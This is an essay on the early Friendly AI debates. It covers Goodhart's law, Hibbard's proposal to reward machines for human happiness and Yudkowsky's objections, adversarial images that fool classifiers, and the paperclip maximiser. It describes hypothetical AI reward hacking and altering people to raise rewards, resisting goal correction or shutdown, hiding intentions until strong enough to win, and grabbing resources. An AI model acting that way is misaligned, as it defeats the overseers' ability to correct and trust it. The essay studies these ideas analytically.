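# Proxy goals and unmentioned values in the early Friendly AI debates

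## The two failures and the people who argued about them

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, gave the name Friendly AI to artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. For more than a decade afterwards, a small circle of researchers, philosophers and amateurs argued about whether anyone could build it. Their main concern was superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. One side claimed that a very powerful machine given a goal would reach it in some way its makers did not intend, and that it would also use up things they cared about but never thought to mention. Hardly anyone tried to prove these claims in the early years. Proponents instead told stories about a machine that earns its reward from human smiles, or one that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

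### A school and its test scores

Suppose an education ministry pays each school according to its pupils' marks in a yearly test of reading and arithmetic. The ministry's *true objective* is a good education for the children, including everything it wants but never wrote down. The test score is a *proxy*, a stated or measured goal that stands in for the true objective. The head teacher tries one timetable after another and keeps whichever raises the score. This makes the head teacher an *optimiser*, which is any process that searches for outcomes that score high on some measure. Optimisers don't have to think, so programs, markets and evolution can all be optimisers.

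A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes its holder considers better. The payment formula works as a very short utility function, far shorter than the one that would describe the ministry's real preferences, if anybody could write it out. Music lessons contribute to a good education but the formula omits them, so music is an *unmentioned value*.

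Now the head cancels music and uses the hour to drill the children on old test papers. Scores rise, but the drill also crowds out story books, and by the end of the year the children recognise question types quickly but read worse than before. This is *proxy failure*, in which pushing the proxy up eventually pushes the true objective down. Meanwhile, nobody in the school is learning an instrument. The head has nothing against music, but it earned no marks and took up an hour that could earn some. This is *indifference failure*, in which an optimiser gives an unmentioned value no weight and can use what that value depends on.

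The same timetable caused both failures, but they need different repairs. If the ministry found a reading test on which drilling did not raise scores, the story books would come back, but music would not, because the hour would now go to reading. If it added music to the formula, it would save music, but drawing and playtime could still be cut and the drilling would continue. The two failures can overlap, since losing music also makes the education worse, so indifference can be one route to proxy failure. They differ in whether the damage falls on the thing people hoped the measure would track or on something outside the measure altogether.

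Proxies can also be flawed from the start, and *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, describes three ways this happens. A proxy can cover only some of the things that matter. It can cover all of them but weigh them badly, as when someone adds two test scores together because nobody knows the right weights. Or it can measure something else that people believe goes along with what they care about. Leaving things out leads most directly to indifference failure, which Neth illustrates with a university department that tries to maximise its publication count. Research improves at first, but because time is limited, the staff then start flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Neth still sees a use for proxies, because people often have to make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure.

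### Goodhart's law

Economists had met this problem decades before. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote a paper on the British experience of managing money for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published it the next year. In it he remarked that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He had in mind a fairly steady relationship between the money supply and what the authorities cared about, prices and economic activity. When they tried to steer prices and activity through the money supply, the relationship broke down. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart later called the remark "a throwaway line in a speech".

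Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Davies, in *Goodhart as Epistemologist*, objects that this is much broader than what Goodhart said. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, which remains a good measure. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox does well to count smallpox infections. Davies thinks the trouble comes from targeting something that only seems related to a hidden quantity of interest, and that "teaching to the test" would be better described as a failure to test for the outcomes you want. His correction is fair, but it helps little when nobody knows how to measure the outcome itself.

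Several mechanisms can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a list of four on 30 December 2017 (the date given in the EA Forum's entry on Goodhart's law). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treat them more fully in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot see it, and so keeps only the cases where a metric M exceeds some threshold.

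In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team picked by height alone. The proxy M is the goal G plus random noise, so a very high M usually reflects both skill and luck. If skill and luck follow bell curves of equal width, candidates who score ten points above average on M will typically be only five points above average on G. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact metric.

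In *extremal* Goodhart, pushing the proxy to extreme values moves the world outside the range where people saw the proxy and the goal correlate. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for, a rule linking its readings to storm damage may be accurate for years of ordinary weather and then fail in a hurricane. A simple curve fitted to data from a narrow range can fail in the same way, because terms too small to notice within that range can dominate outside it.

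*Causal* Goodhart happens when acting on the proxy changes the causes that tied it to the goal. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the model was accurate before the windmills were built. A simpler example is a teacher who alters students' grades, which changes the metric without improving their learning.

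In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents exploit the proxy to serve their own goals. The usual example, which may be legend, comes from colonial India, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. From the ministry's point of view, the head teacher's drill is also an example, because the payment formula gave the head a reason to raise marks by any means available.

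### When the debate took up the name

The people arguing about Friendly AI mostly didn't refer to Goodhart's law, and spoke instead of genies, wishes and contracts with the Devil. The earliest post to connect the law to Friendly AI by name appears to be *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, which a contributor under the name blogospheroid published on the discussion site LessWrong on 13 March 2010, almost nine years after Yudkowsky's first long treatment of Friendly AI. Most of the post concerns factories and bureaucracies, but its remedies include Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want on fuller reflection, so that the goal would be completely defined and nobody would need a proxy. A second LessWrong post, *Is Google Paperclipping the Web?*, followed on 10 May. Google's early ranking method treated links from other sites as a sign of quality, so owners of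 bad sites manufactured links. The author presented this as a small real example of the problem in the paperclip story.

*Goodhart's Law and Genies*, another LessWrong post, written in 2010 and published later, applies the idea to a superintelligence. In its example, someone asks a robot with complete control over matter for a mango. Every mango in history has been less than a metre across and has contained at least a million strands of mango DNA, and nothing else has ever met both conditions. The robot could hand over a small yellow sphere full of mango DNA, which meets both conditions but which no human would call a mango. This looks like the extremal variant, since the rule worked until something could build objects that had never existed in nature. But a co-author of the 2018 paper on the four variants, commenting under the post, did not really count it as a case of Goodhart's law. He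 called it an underspecified goal, which can lead to Goodhart problems. The post's author saw two broad solutions, a machine that understands human concepts better or a machine with less power to create new things, and had more hope for the first.

Yudkowsky eventually coined his own term. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped create, combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis. For example, you might have ten options and choose whichever looks best. Five are worth $10 each, and your estimates of them are typically off by $2. The other five would each lose you $20, and your estimates of them are typically off by $100. If the errors are normally distributed, you will pick one of the losing five about nine times in ten, even though none of your estimates is biased, because the largest overestimates come from the options you know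 least about. More options make this worse. Similarly, a superintelligence searching a vast space of plans with a slightly mistaken utility function will tend to settle on plans whose value the function overestimates most. A genie that simply looks for very high scores will find the loopholes in a wish without any malice, because loopholes produce unusually high scores.

It was less clear exactly when the curse does harm. Garrabrant pointed out that when two positively correlated quantities follow a joint bell curve, picking the highest value of the one you can see is still the best way to get a high value of the one you cannot. Regressional error by itself therefore makes the result fall short of what the measure suggested, but optimising the measure does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which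 further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error, or how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are, with long tails favouring the strong law. Proxy failure in the sense of this section requires the strong law, and something like it is an unstated assumption in all the stories from the 2000s.

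### The forums, the founding document and the parties

The argument began on mailing lists. Many of the later debaters knew one another in the 1990s from the Extropians list, which was for transhumanists, people who hoped technology would remove the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4, to discuss superintelligence and its consequences. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From 2006 he wrote essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 the essays and much of their audience moved to LessWrong.

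The Institute published the founding document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), on 15 June 2001. It spends some 280 pages on how to build a benevolent goal system. Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by outward behaviour, as actions that benefit people and do not harm them, and applied the term to AI advanced enough to make real plans in the world. He cared little about lists of rules. He thought the part unique to the problem was what he called structure, which meant building a machine that has the goal of learning what is Friendly. Such a machine could correct a programmer's mistake about what counts as good.

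Yudkowsky borrowed his standard of caution from engineering. A cautious engineer assumes half the expected traffic when estimating a toll bridge's revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy lorries, when deciding how strong to make it. Similarly, he argued, the designer of a Friendly AI should assume that the machine will go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it will have its own advanced nanotechnology, and that nobody will be able to constrain it by force. A first version would have to get through this with "zero nonrecoverable errors". Yudkowsky also thought the very fast rise was the most likely outcome, not just a cautious assumption.

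Most of the cases in the debate assume this very capable optimiser that nobody can correct from outside, which makes them different from the school. A ministry that sees reading decline can change the test next year, but nobody could replace the first proxy given to such an optimiser. A reader who expects slow progress, with many chances to notice and repair mistakes, can fully accept Goodhart's law and still find the conclusions too strong.

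*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already contains a story of the later type. An AI instructed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky attributed the story to a sceptic and called such Devil's-contract scenarios mostly anthropomorphic. He answered that everyone in the audience recognises the outcome as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood the judgement they were using might need no compromises in its design. Some of his opponents later made much the same argument against him.

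Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote an admiring endorsement of the document, but by 2010 he had publicly rejected the Institute's central warning. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument into academic writing with the paperclip maximiser in 2003 and the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, attacked the reasoning behind the stories, most fully in a 2014 paper about a machine that drugs people to make them happy.

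The earliest sustained dispute was between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard favoured reinforcement learning, training in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely, with human happiness as the source of the reward. Yudkowsky objected on SL4 that such a system would "short out" once it could modify itself, since it would see its own reward mechanism as a threat to its current goals and delete it. Hibbard (2002) replied in *Re: FAI and SSSM* on 12 December that Yudkowsky had too crude a learner in mind. He argued that a robust learner has to work out which of its past actions led to a later reward, that it needs a model of the world to do so, and that planning towards goals emerges from this. The two men disagreed about nearly every detail of the machine, but both thought the key to human safety was the values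 that people give it when they design it.

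## Rewarding a machine for human smiles

Hibbard (2001) published his plan in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics newsletter, the same year *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. He predicted intelligent machines within about a hundred years and asked how people could stay safe among them. He rejected the best-known answer, the three laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots in 1942. Hibbard argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in its own rules.

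Hibbard proposed designing the machine's values instead. In people, emotions are the values that guide learning, and he wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. Engineers would begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and treat the predictions as rewards. The recogniser's output is a proxy for the true objective, human happiness.

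Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised a single number, such as average happiness, might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each child and puts her effort where it is needed, though he did not explain how to compute a reward that works like a mother's love. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest.

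### Frozen goals, drugs and mannequins

Yudkowsky's first objections, on SL4 in December 2002, were about whether a machine would keep its reward mechanism, not about smiley faces. Hibbard replied that only a crude learner would delete the mechanism, and Yudkowsky answered the same day that a better learner would do the same. He argued that a machine that can predict possible futures scores each one by its current goals, so it has reason to remove any mechanism that might change them. In his phrase, the system "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can edit its own code.

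Hibbard accepted much of this the next day and counted it as an advantage. He argued that a machine able to predict how a change would affect its values would refuse harmful changes, and so would keep serving human happiness. He compared it to a sane mother, who would refuse to modify her brain to stop loving her children. He did not think a machine could discard reinforcement learning altogether, because it would need to keep learning as long as it could not predict the world perfectly. But a machine that refused changes to its values would keep whatever goal it already had, even a mistaken one. If that goal was to get high readings from a smile recogniser, nobody could correct it.

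Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if people had goals beyond happiness, or if the programmers had made a philosophical mistake about what is good. Hibbard replied, "Getting what I want makes me happy." This is often true, but people can also be made happy without getting what they want. A woman who wants to write a novel may be happy when she finishes it, but a machine that could make her equally happy some other way would not need the novel. Hibbard agreed that programmers' errors were a major issue for any design, and wanted people to approach the most powerful machines slowly.

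In May 2003 the argument turned to ways of producing happiness, or the appearance of it, that nobody would want. Durant Schoon, another contributor to the lists, warned that a machine that followed Hibbard's goal literally could invade everyone's brain with microscopic robots that induce bliss. Hibbard answered that brain chemicals give only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. He also thought his plan kept humans "in the loop", because happiness is how a human brain registers that things are going well, and a machine that valued happiness would follow people's values as they changed.

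Yudkowsky had meanwhile challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule that a government could enforce. On 29 May Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, be required to have human happiness as its only initial reward. Experts in human behaviour would have to train the algorithm that recognises happiness. Yudkowsky replied that an imaginary drug he called euphoride would satisfy the rule, and so would quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins. He argued that the machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

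Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky's argument described a simple reflex. An intelligent mind, he said, would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Babies begin by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and grow from this to love their mothers. Hibbard himself valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but he had never thought to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would rule out any definition of values concrete enough to apply, and that the Singularity Institute had left its top goal so vague that powerful people could interpret it to suit themselves.

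Schoon had already asked why a machine's simple values should grow in this way. Hibbard answered that they would grow by the same process that creates subgoals. The problem with this answer is that a machine will drop a subgoal when it finds an easier way to reach the goal above it. If a machine keeps families together only for their happy sounds, it could get those sounds more easily from a tape recorder. Hibbard cares about his wife, and the sound matters to him because it shows how she is. For his example to carry over, training would have to make a machine care about the people behind the signal. Babies do grow up to care in this way, but they start with brains that evolution shaped for social life. Yudkowsky had argued in December that programmers would have to transfer this moral complexity to a machine, because reinforcement alone would not produce it.

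### The draft chapter and the tank story

In 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in a draft chapter he circulated for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and asked whether a trained network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If so, he wrote, a superintelligence with that network as its reward might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) quoted the passage in *Reply to AIRisk* and complained that Yudkowsky preferred drama to reason.

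Yudkowsky paired the smiley example with a story about tanks, which he tells at greater length in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The US Army wants a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies another 100 photographs that they had kept back for testing. But when the Pentagon runs its own tests, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on kept-back photographs, the usual safeguard, didn't reveal the problem because those photographs had the same flaw.

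The tank story is probably not true. In the notes to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 version of the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the story "may be apocryphal" and that he could not find a first-hand report. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, reproduces a version in which the tanks are in the sun and the empty woods are under cloud. *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post, includes an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who says the story comes from him. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting afterwards that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. If he remembers correctly, the story began as a comment from the audience, and later tellers added the failed Pentagon test. Yudkowsky called it a parable in 2008, and said that failures of this type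 are a real concern for anyone who builds or tests neural networks. He is right about that, but the story is not evidence of how often such failures occur.

### Telling apart and classifying

Hibbard sent three complaints on 5 June 2006. He said that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, that he had since replaced the 2001 plan, and that a recogniser built in the age of superintelligence would be more accurate than any human. He wrote, "You should not assume such a poor implementation of my idea." In his public reply he used the last complaint to argue that Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face. On 7 June he asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness.

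Hibbard's own column weakens this charge. In 2001 the recogniser was a relatively simple machine, which engineers would build first and then connect to a far more capable one. A brilliant planner can have a crude reward, just as a chemist can know how saccharin differs from sugar and still like it in her coffee. Yudkowsky had made a similar point on 6 June. The machine is the code, so it does not get to review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they do not count. Once it can make them, they far outnumber the programmers' frowns.

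Yudkowsky answered more fully on 12 June. A machine can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but to sort them into good and bad examples it needs a rule that neither picture contains. In his illustration, the machine trains on fifteen labelled items and then, as a superintelligence, encounters eighteen new ones.

| Kind of item | In training | Among the new items | Classification people want | Another classification that fits |
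|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3, all "plus" | 2 | plus | plus |
| Dogs, cats, boats and cars | 12, all "minus" | 8 | minus | minus |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | none | 5 | minus | minus |
| Tiny smileys | none | 3 | minus | plus |

A rule such as "a smiling person" gives the classification that people want, while one such as "two eyes above an upturned curve" gives the other. Both rules match all fifteen training labels and differ on only three of the eighteen new items, which are the ones that matter. No item appears in both sets, so all 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort the new items are consistent with the training labels. The learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favor some rules over others that fit the data equally well, determines how it sorts them.

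The example's training set contains no unhappy people, so "any human face" would fit it too. *Magical Categories* replaces the dogs with frowning faces. This rules out that mistake but makes the smiley outcome more plausible, because the shape of the mouth is now an easy way to separate the smiles from everything else.

*Magical Categories* also counts the possible rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, which makes 2^65,536 possible images. A rule can accept or reject each image, so there are 2 to the power of 2^65,536 possible rules. Each labeled image eliminates half of the remaining rules, and a learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image to settle on one. Any practical learner must therefore rely on its bias to classify almost every image, and the count doesn't show whether that bias resembles a human one.

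### Agreement as the reward

In his reply of 15 June, Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do. He pointed out that people constantly depend on agreeing about classifications to know what others mean. The learner would face some ambiguous cases, but people are nearly unanimous that a molecular smiley is not a human. Hibbard also insisted that reinforcement learning is a general problem that many algorithms can solve. He believed that human brains learn by reinforcement and have human concepts, so Yudkowsky could not refute him by picking one weak algorithm.

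Hibbard had made human agreement part of the design in 2004. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the humans it currently recognised. Another would learn how to act, rewarded by human happiness as the first set had learned to recognise it. The first set would never stop learning, so the machine could keep up as technology changed people. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he then replaced immediate pleasure with expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He dismissed the "smiling dolls" criticism as absurd because it assumed that humans would be better than superintelligent machines at recognising human happiness.

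In the 2006 emails Hibbard abandoned hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the plan, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and models what makes each of them happy in the long term and how they affect one another. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it never gains by killing unhappy people. It combines everyone's happiness so that it has no reason to change the size of the population, and it gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared these conditions to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. This was a little unfair, since the rule about the dead repairs a fault that Hibbard had noticed in 2001. Still, Yudkowsky's objection was about how the machine recognises happiness, and most of the conditions are about how to add it up afterwards.

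He thought the 2004 design had the same flaw one step further back, because the machine receives only evidence of agreement, such as a person saying yes, and could manufacture that evidence. In June 2006 he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories* he imagined the machine mass-producing something like programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

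Continued learning does help with the eighteen items. If someone shows the machine a tiny smiley and people say no, it revises its rule. This works as long as the machine cannot choose whose reactions it gets, so a lot depends on whether people catch its mistakes before it becomes powerful. In a commentary published with the 2012 chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to superhuman intelligence without explaining how it comes about, while real engineering goes through cycles of testing and refinement. If ability grows slowly, programmers might well catch the machine making crude dolls years before it can make molecular ones. Yudkowsky had already answered this in 2003 by suggesting that the machine might behave well until it calculated that it could win.

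### The case against simple words

*Magical Categories* attributes Hibbard's confidence to two errors. He underestimated how complicated a concept becomes when people use it for the sake of something they value. Someone sorting artworks may say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, but someone designing a superintelligence's reward would exclude her because she is only paint. Yudkowsky's other example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became a national dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. The considerations that divide people over such a case did not affect how anyone labelled the old pictures, so no learner could recover them from the labels.

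Yudkowsky called the other error anthropomorphic optimism. By this he meant that Hibbard had looked for plans he himself would like, and a galaxy filled with smiley faces ranked so low by that standard that he could not believe a superintelligence would choose it.

The essay then supposes that the recogniser classifies every human facial expression as Hibbard would. Yudkowsky argued that the machine would still work properly only while it was too weak to get smiles without pleasing its programmers. Later it would take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. This is a better argument against the 2001 plan than the smileys were, because even a machine that recognises every expression correctly would end up producing smiles that have nothing to do with happiness.

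Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the essay. Judging by Yudkowsky's answer, Legg thought that a superintelligence would form deep abstractions and would not confuse a tiny smiley with a happy person. Yudkowsky replied that the smile of someone with half their face burned off is also unusual, and that knowing this does not settle whether it counts. He also argued that a thing has no single correct deep abstraction. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He added that a machine able to distinguish smiling faces from happiness would still pursue smiling faces, which counted against Hibbard's plan. This argument works well against the 2001 column but less well against the later designs, which rewarded the machine for long-term satisfaction as people themselves recognise it.

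### Ordinary pictures and optimised ones

Learned systems have mostly vindicated Hibbard on ordinary recognition. Image classifiers easily separate photographs of people from cartoon smileys. A language model can explain, when asked, why tiny molecular smileys would not count as human happiness, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. Training on huge amounts of text and images produced categories that often match human ones on examples no one had labelled, so the vast number of rules that fit the data was a poor guide to which rule a network would learn. Later critics of the essay also often point out that it mocked the idea of making a chess program by showing a neural network winning and losing games. Strong chess programs now use networks that learned to judge positions from examples, although the best ones combine the network with search.

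A recogniser may label ordinary pictures correctly, but a machine rewarded for high scores would search for whatever scores highest instead. Researchers can run a small version of this search on an image classifier. They start with random noise, or a photograph of a cat, and work out for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would raise the score for "smiling person". They then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. The result often still looks like noise or a cat, but the classifier labels it a smiling person with near certainty.

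A simple example shows how an accurate classifier can be this fragile. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 65,536 pixels by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If every pixel in a plain grey picture changes by one hundredth of the range from black (0) to white (1), in random directions, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 2.6. If each pixel instead changes in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 655. A person would barely notice either change. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in a similar way. Ordinary photographs almost never contain the pixel patterns that exploit this weakness.

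Engineers can make a classifier harder to fool by also training it on altered pictures. This sometimes makes the highest-scoring pictures look more like the real thing, but it has not reliably removed the weakness. The comparison with Hibbard's machine is imperfect, because the researchers feed pixels straight into the network and often know all its internal numbers, while his machine would have to arrange objects in front of a camera. A superintelligence with the recogniser inside it would face few such obstacles. It probably wouldn't choose smiley faces, though, because the highest-scoring pictures often look like nothing anyone had in mind. Yudkowsky's prediction was therefore too specific, but these experiments support his reason for expecting trouble.

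### The error that Hibbard conceded

By 2012 Hibbard saw a different fault in his plan. That April, he and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, discussed whether machines could learn human values (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*). Hibbard was still optimistic that they could. Programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language had done better than those built on linguists' rules, and he expected the same for values. But he accepted that recent papers by Daniel Dewey, and by Ring and Orseau, had shown problems with machines that receive their rewards from the environment.

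Hibbard (2012) admitted in a short September note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, that the plan had the same problem. The machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction".

This can happen even if the machine recognises everything correctly. Suppose a satisfying life takes health, friends, freedom and absorbing work. The machine could spend decades providing these for everyone, or it could alter people's brains so that a warm room is enough to satisfy them. In both cases it would correctly detect that people are deeply satisfied with their lives, but altering their brains would take far less effort. Doing so would change the source of the machine's reward, and the reward would not depend on what people wanted before the change.

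Hibbard had faced a similar objection six years earlier. On 8 June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 contributor, said that the machine could simply leave everyone's pleasure centres, or their "satisfaction centers", switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which involves activity, love, work and good conversation, and that the machine would share their view. In the same email he said that the signs of happiness might change as humans evolved, so the machine should keep relearning them from people. But if the machine alters people, it will then be relearning from the altered people, who may well agree that a warm room is all anyone needs. His 2005 paper had even cited new ways of modifying humans as a reason for constant relearning, but it did not discuss what would happen if the machine did the modifying.

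Each of his designs therefore has its own weakness. If engineers permanently freeze the recogniser, the machine can search for whatever fools it, and if the recogniser keeps learning from people, the machine can change those people.

Which of these a machine would do depends on how it scores possible futures, which was also at issue in the 2002 dispute. If it scores them by the standards it holds today, a population in warm rooms scores badly and the machine has no reason to create one. But it also has a reason to protect those standards from correction, which was Yudkowsky's freezing problem. If it scores futures by the reward it expects to receive in them, it has no reason to protect today's standards, but it gains by altering whatever determines the reward, whether that is a human brain or its own sensors. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Dewey proposed building agents that learn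 what to value instead of agents that maximise reward. Hibbard similarly preferred goals that are not limited to rewards sent from outside. He wrote that his new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, superseded the old plan.

He never accepted the argument about smiley faces. In the 2012 note, he still called it an error and said that the "true error" he now admitted made the argument moot.

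## The paperclip maximiser and harm from indifference

Hibbard's machine took its reward from something to do with people, but the best-known example from these debates, the paperclip maximiser, has a goal that leaves people out. Bostrom mentions it twice in six pages in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first mention is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions. Bostrom wrote that its motives need not resemble human ones, and that its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He later explained that such a machine might come about if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then start turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

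Bostrom added that the machine would resist any attempt to change its goal, for much the same reason Yudkowsky had given Hibbard in 2002. Like Hibbard, he found this reassuring if the machine was friendly, because it would have just as much reason to stay friendly. He ended the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology used in war.

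### Two claims to the paperclips

Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips in passing a few months earlier, in an argument on the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He said that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion other than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not present the paperclips as a new idea.

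Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July 2003, and it was on his website by early August. Yudkowsky's message is more than four months older, but authors usually write conference papers well ahead, and the two men knew each other's work. In the paper, Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so. Editors of the LessWrong wiki have credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky.

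Bostrom and Yudkowsky also draw different lessons from the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's version, people choose a bad goal and the machine faithfully pursues it. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people train a machine for one goal, but the training leaves it with another that nobody chose and that looks random to a human. This goal happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes, which might look a bit like paperclips. To avoid confusion between the two versions, the LessWrong wiki has renamed its article *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*.

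Yudkowsky's 2003 sentence and Bostrom's first mention both fit either reading, because they describe the finished machine and not how it got its goal. But the two readings need different fixes. Better instructions would have helped the programmers in Bostrom's version, while those in Yudkowsky's could write perfect instructions and still get a machine that makes squiggles.

### How indifference does harm

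A machine harms people through indifference only if three conditions hold, however it came by its goal. It must give no weight to people, have a use for something they depend on, and have the power to take it. A chess program on a laptop meets only the first condition. It gives no weight to farmers, but it has no use for their fields and no way to take them.

An older version of LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* opens with a remark from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the one with the smiley faces. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This is slightly misleading, because human bodies make up only about one part in ten trillion of Earth's mass, so a machine looking for atoms could leave them until last. People would die much sooner, from losing the sunlight, farmland and air they need. An exchange published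 by Econlib (2016) puts the argument in economic terms, as the opportunity cost of leaving someone alive, measured in the paperclips the machine could have made.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the standard argument for the second condition, which may look like the weakest because few tasks seem to need farmland. Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot and claimed that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Nobody has to program these behaviours, because a robot that is switched off wins no games and one with more computing power plays better. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. In *AGI-08 Talk*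 (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short talk about *The Basic AI Drives*, he listed space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal.

Omohundro assumed that advanced machines will act as if they were maximising a utility function, and he argued for this too. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. A machine that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such preferences. But consistent preferences can still be narrow. A chess machine whose goal concerns only its next move, due in thirty seconds, has little time to acquire anything.

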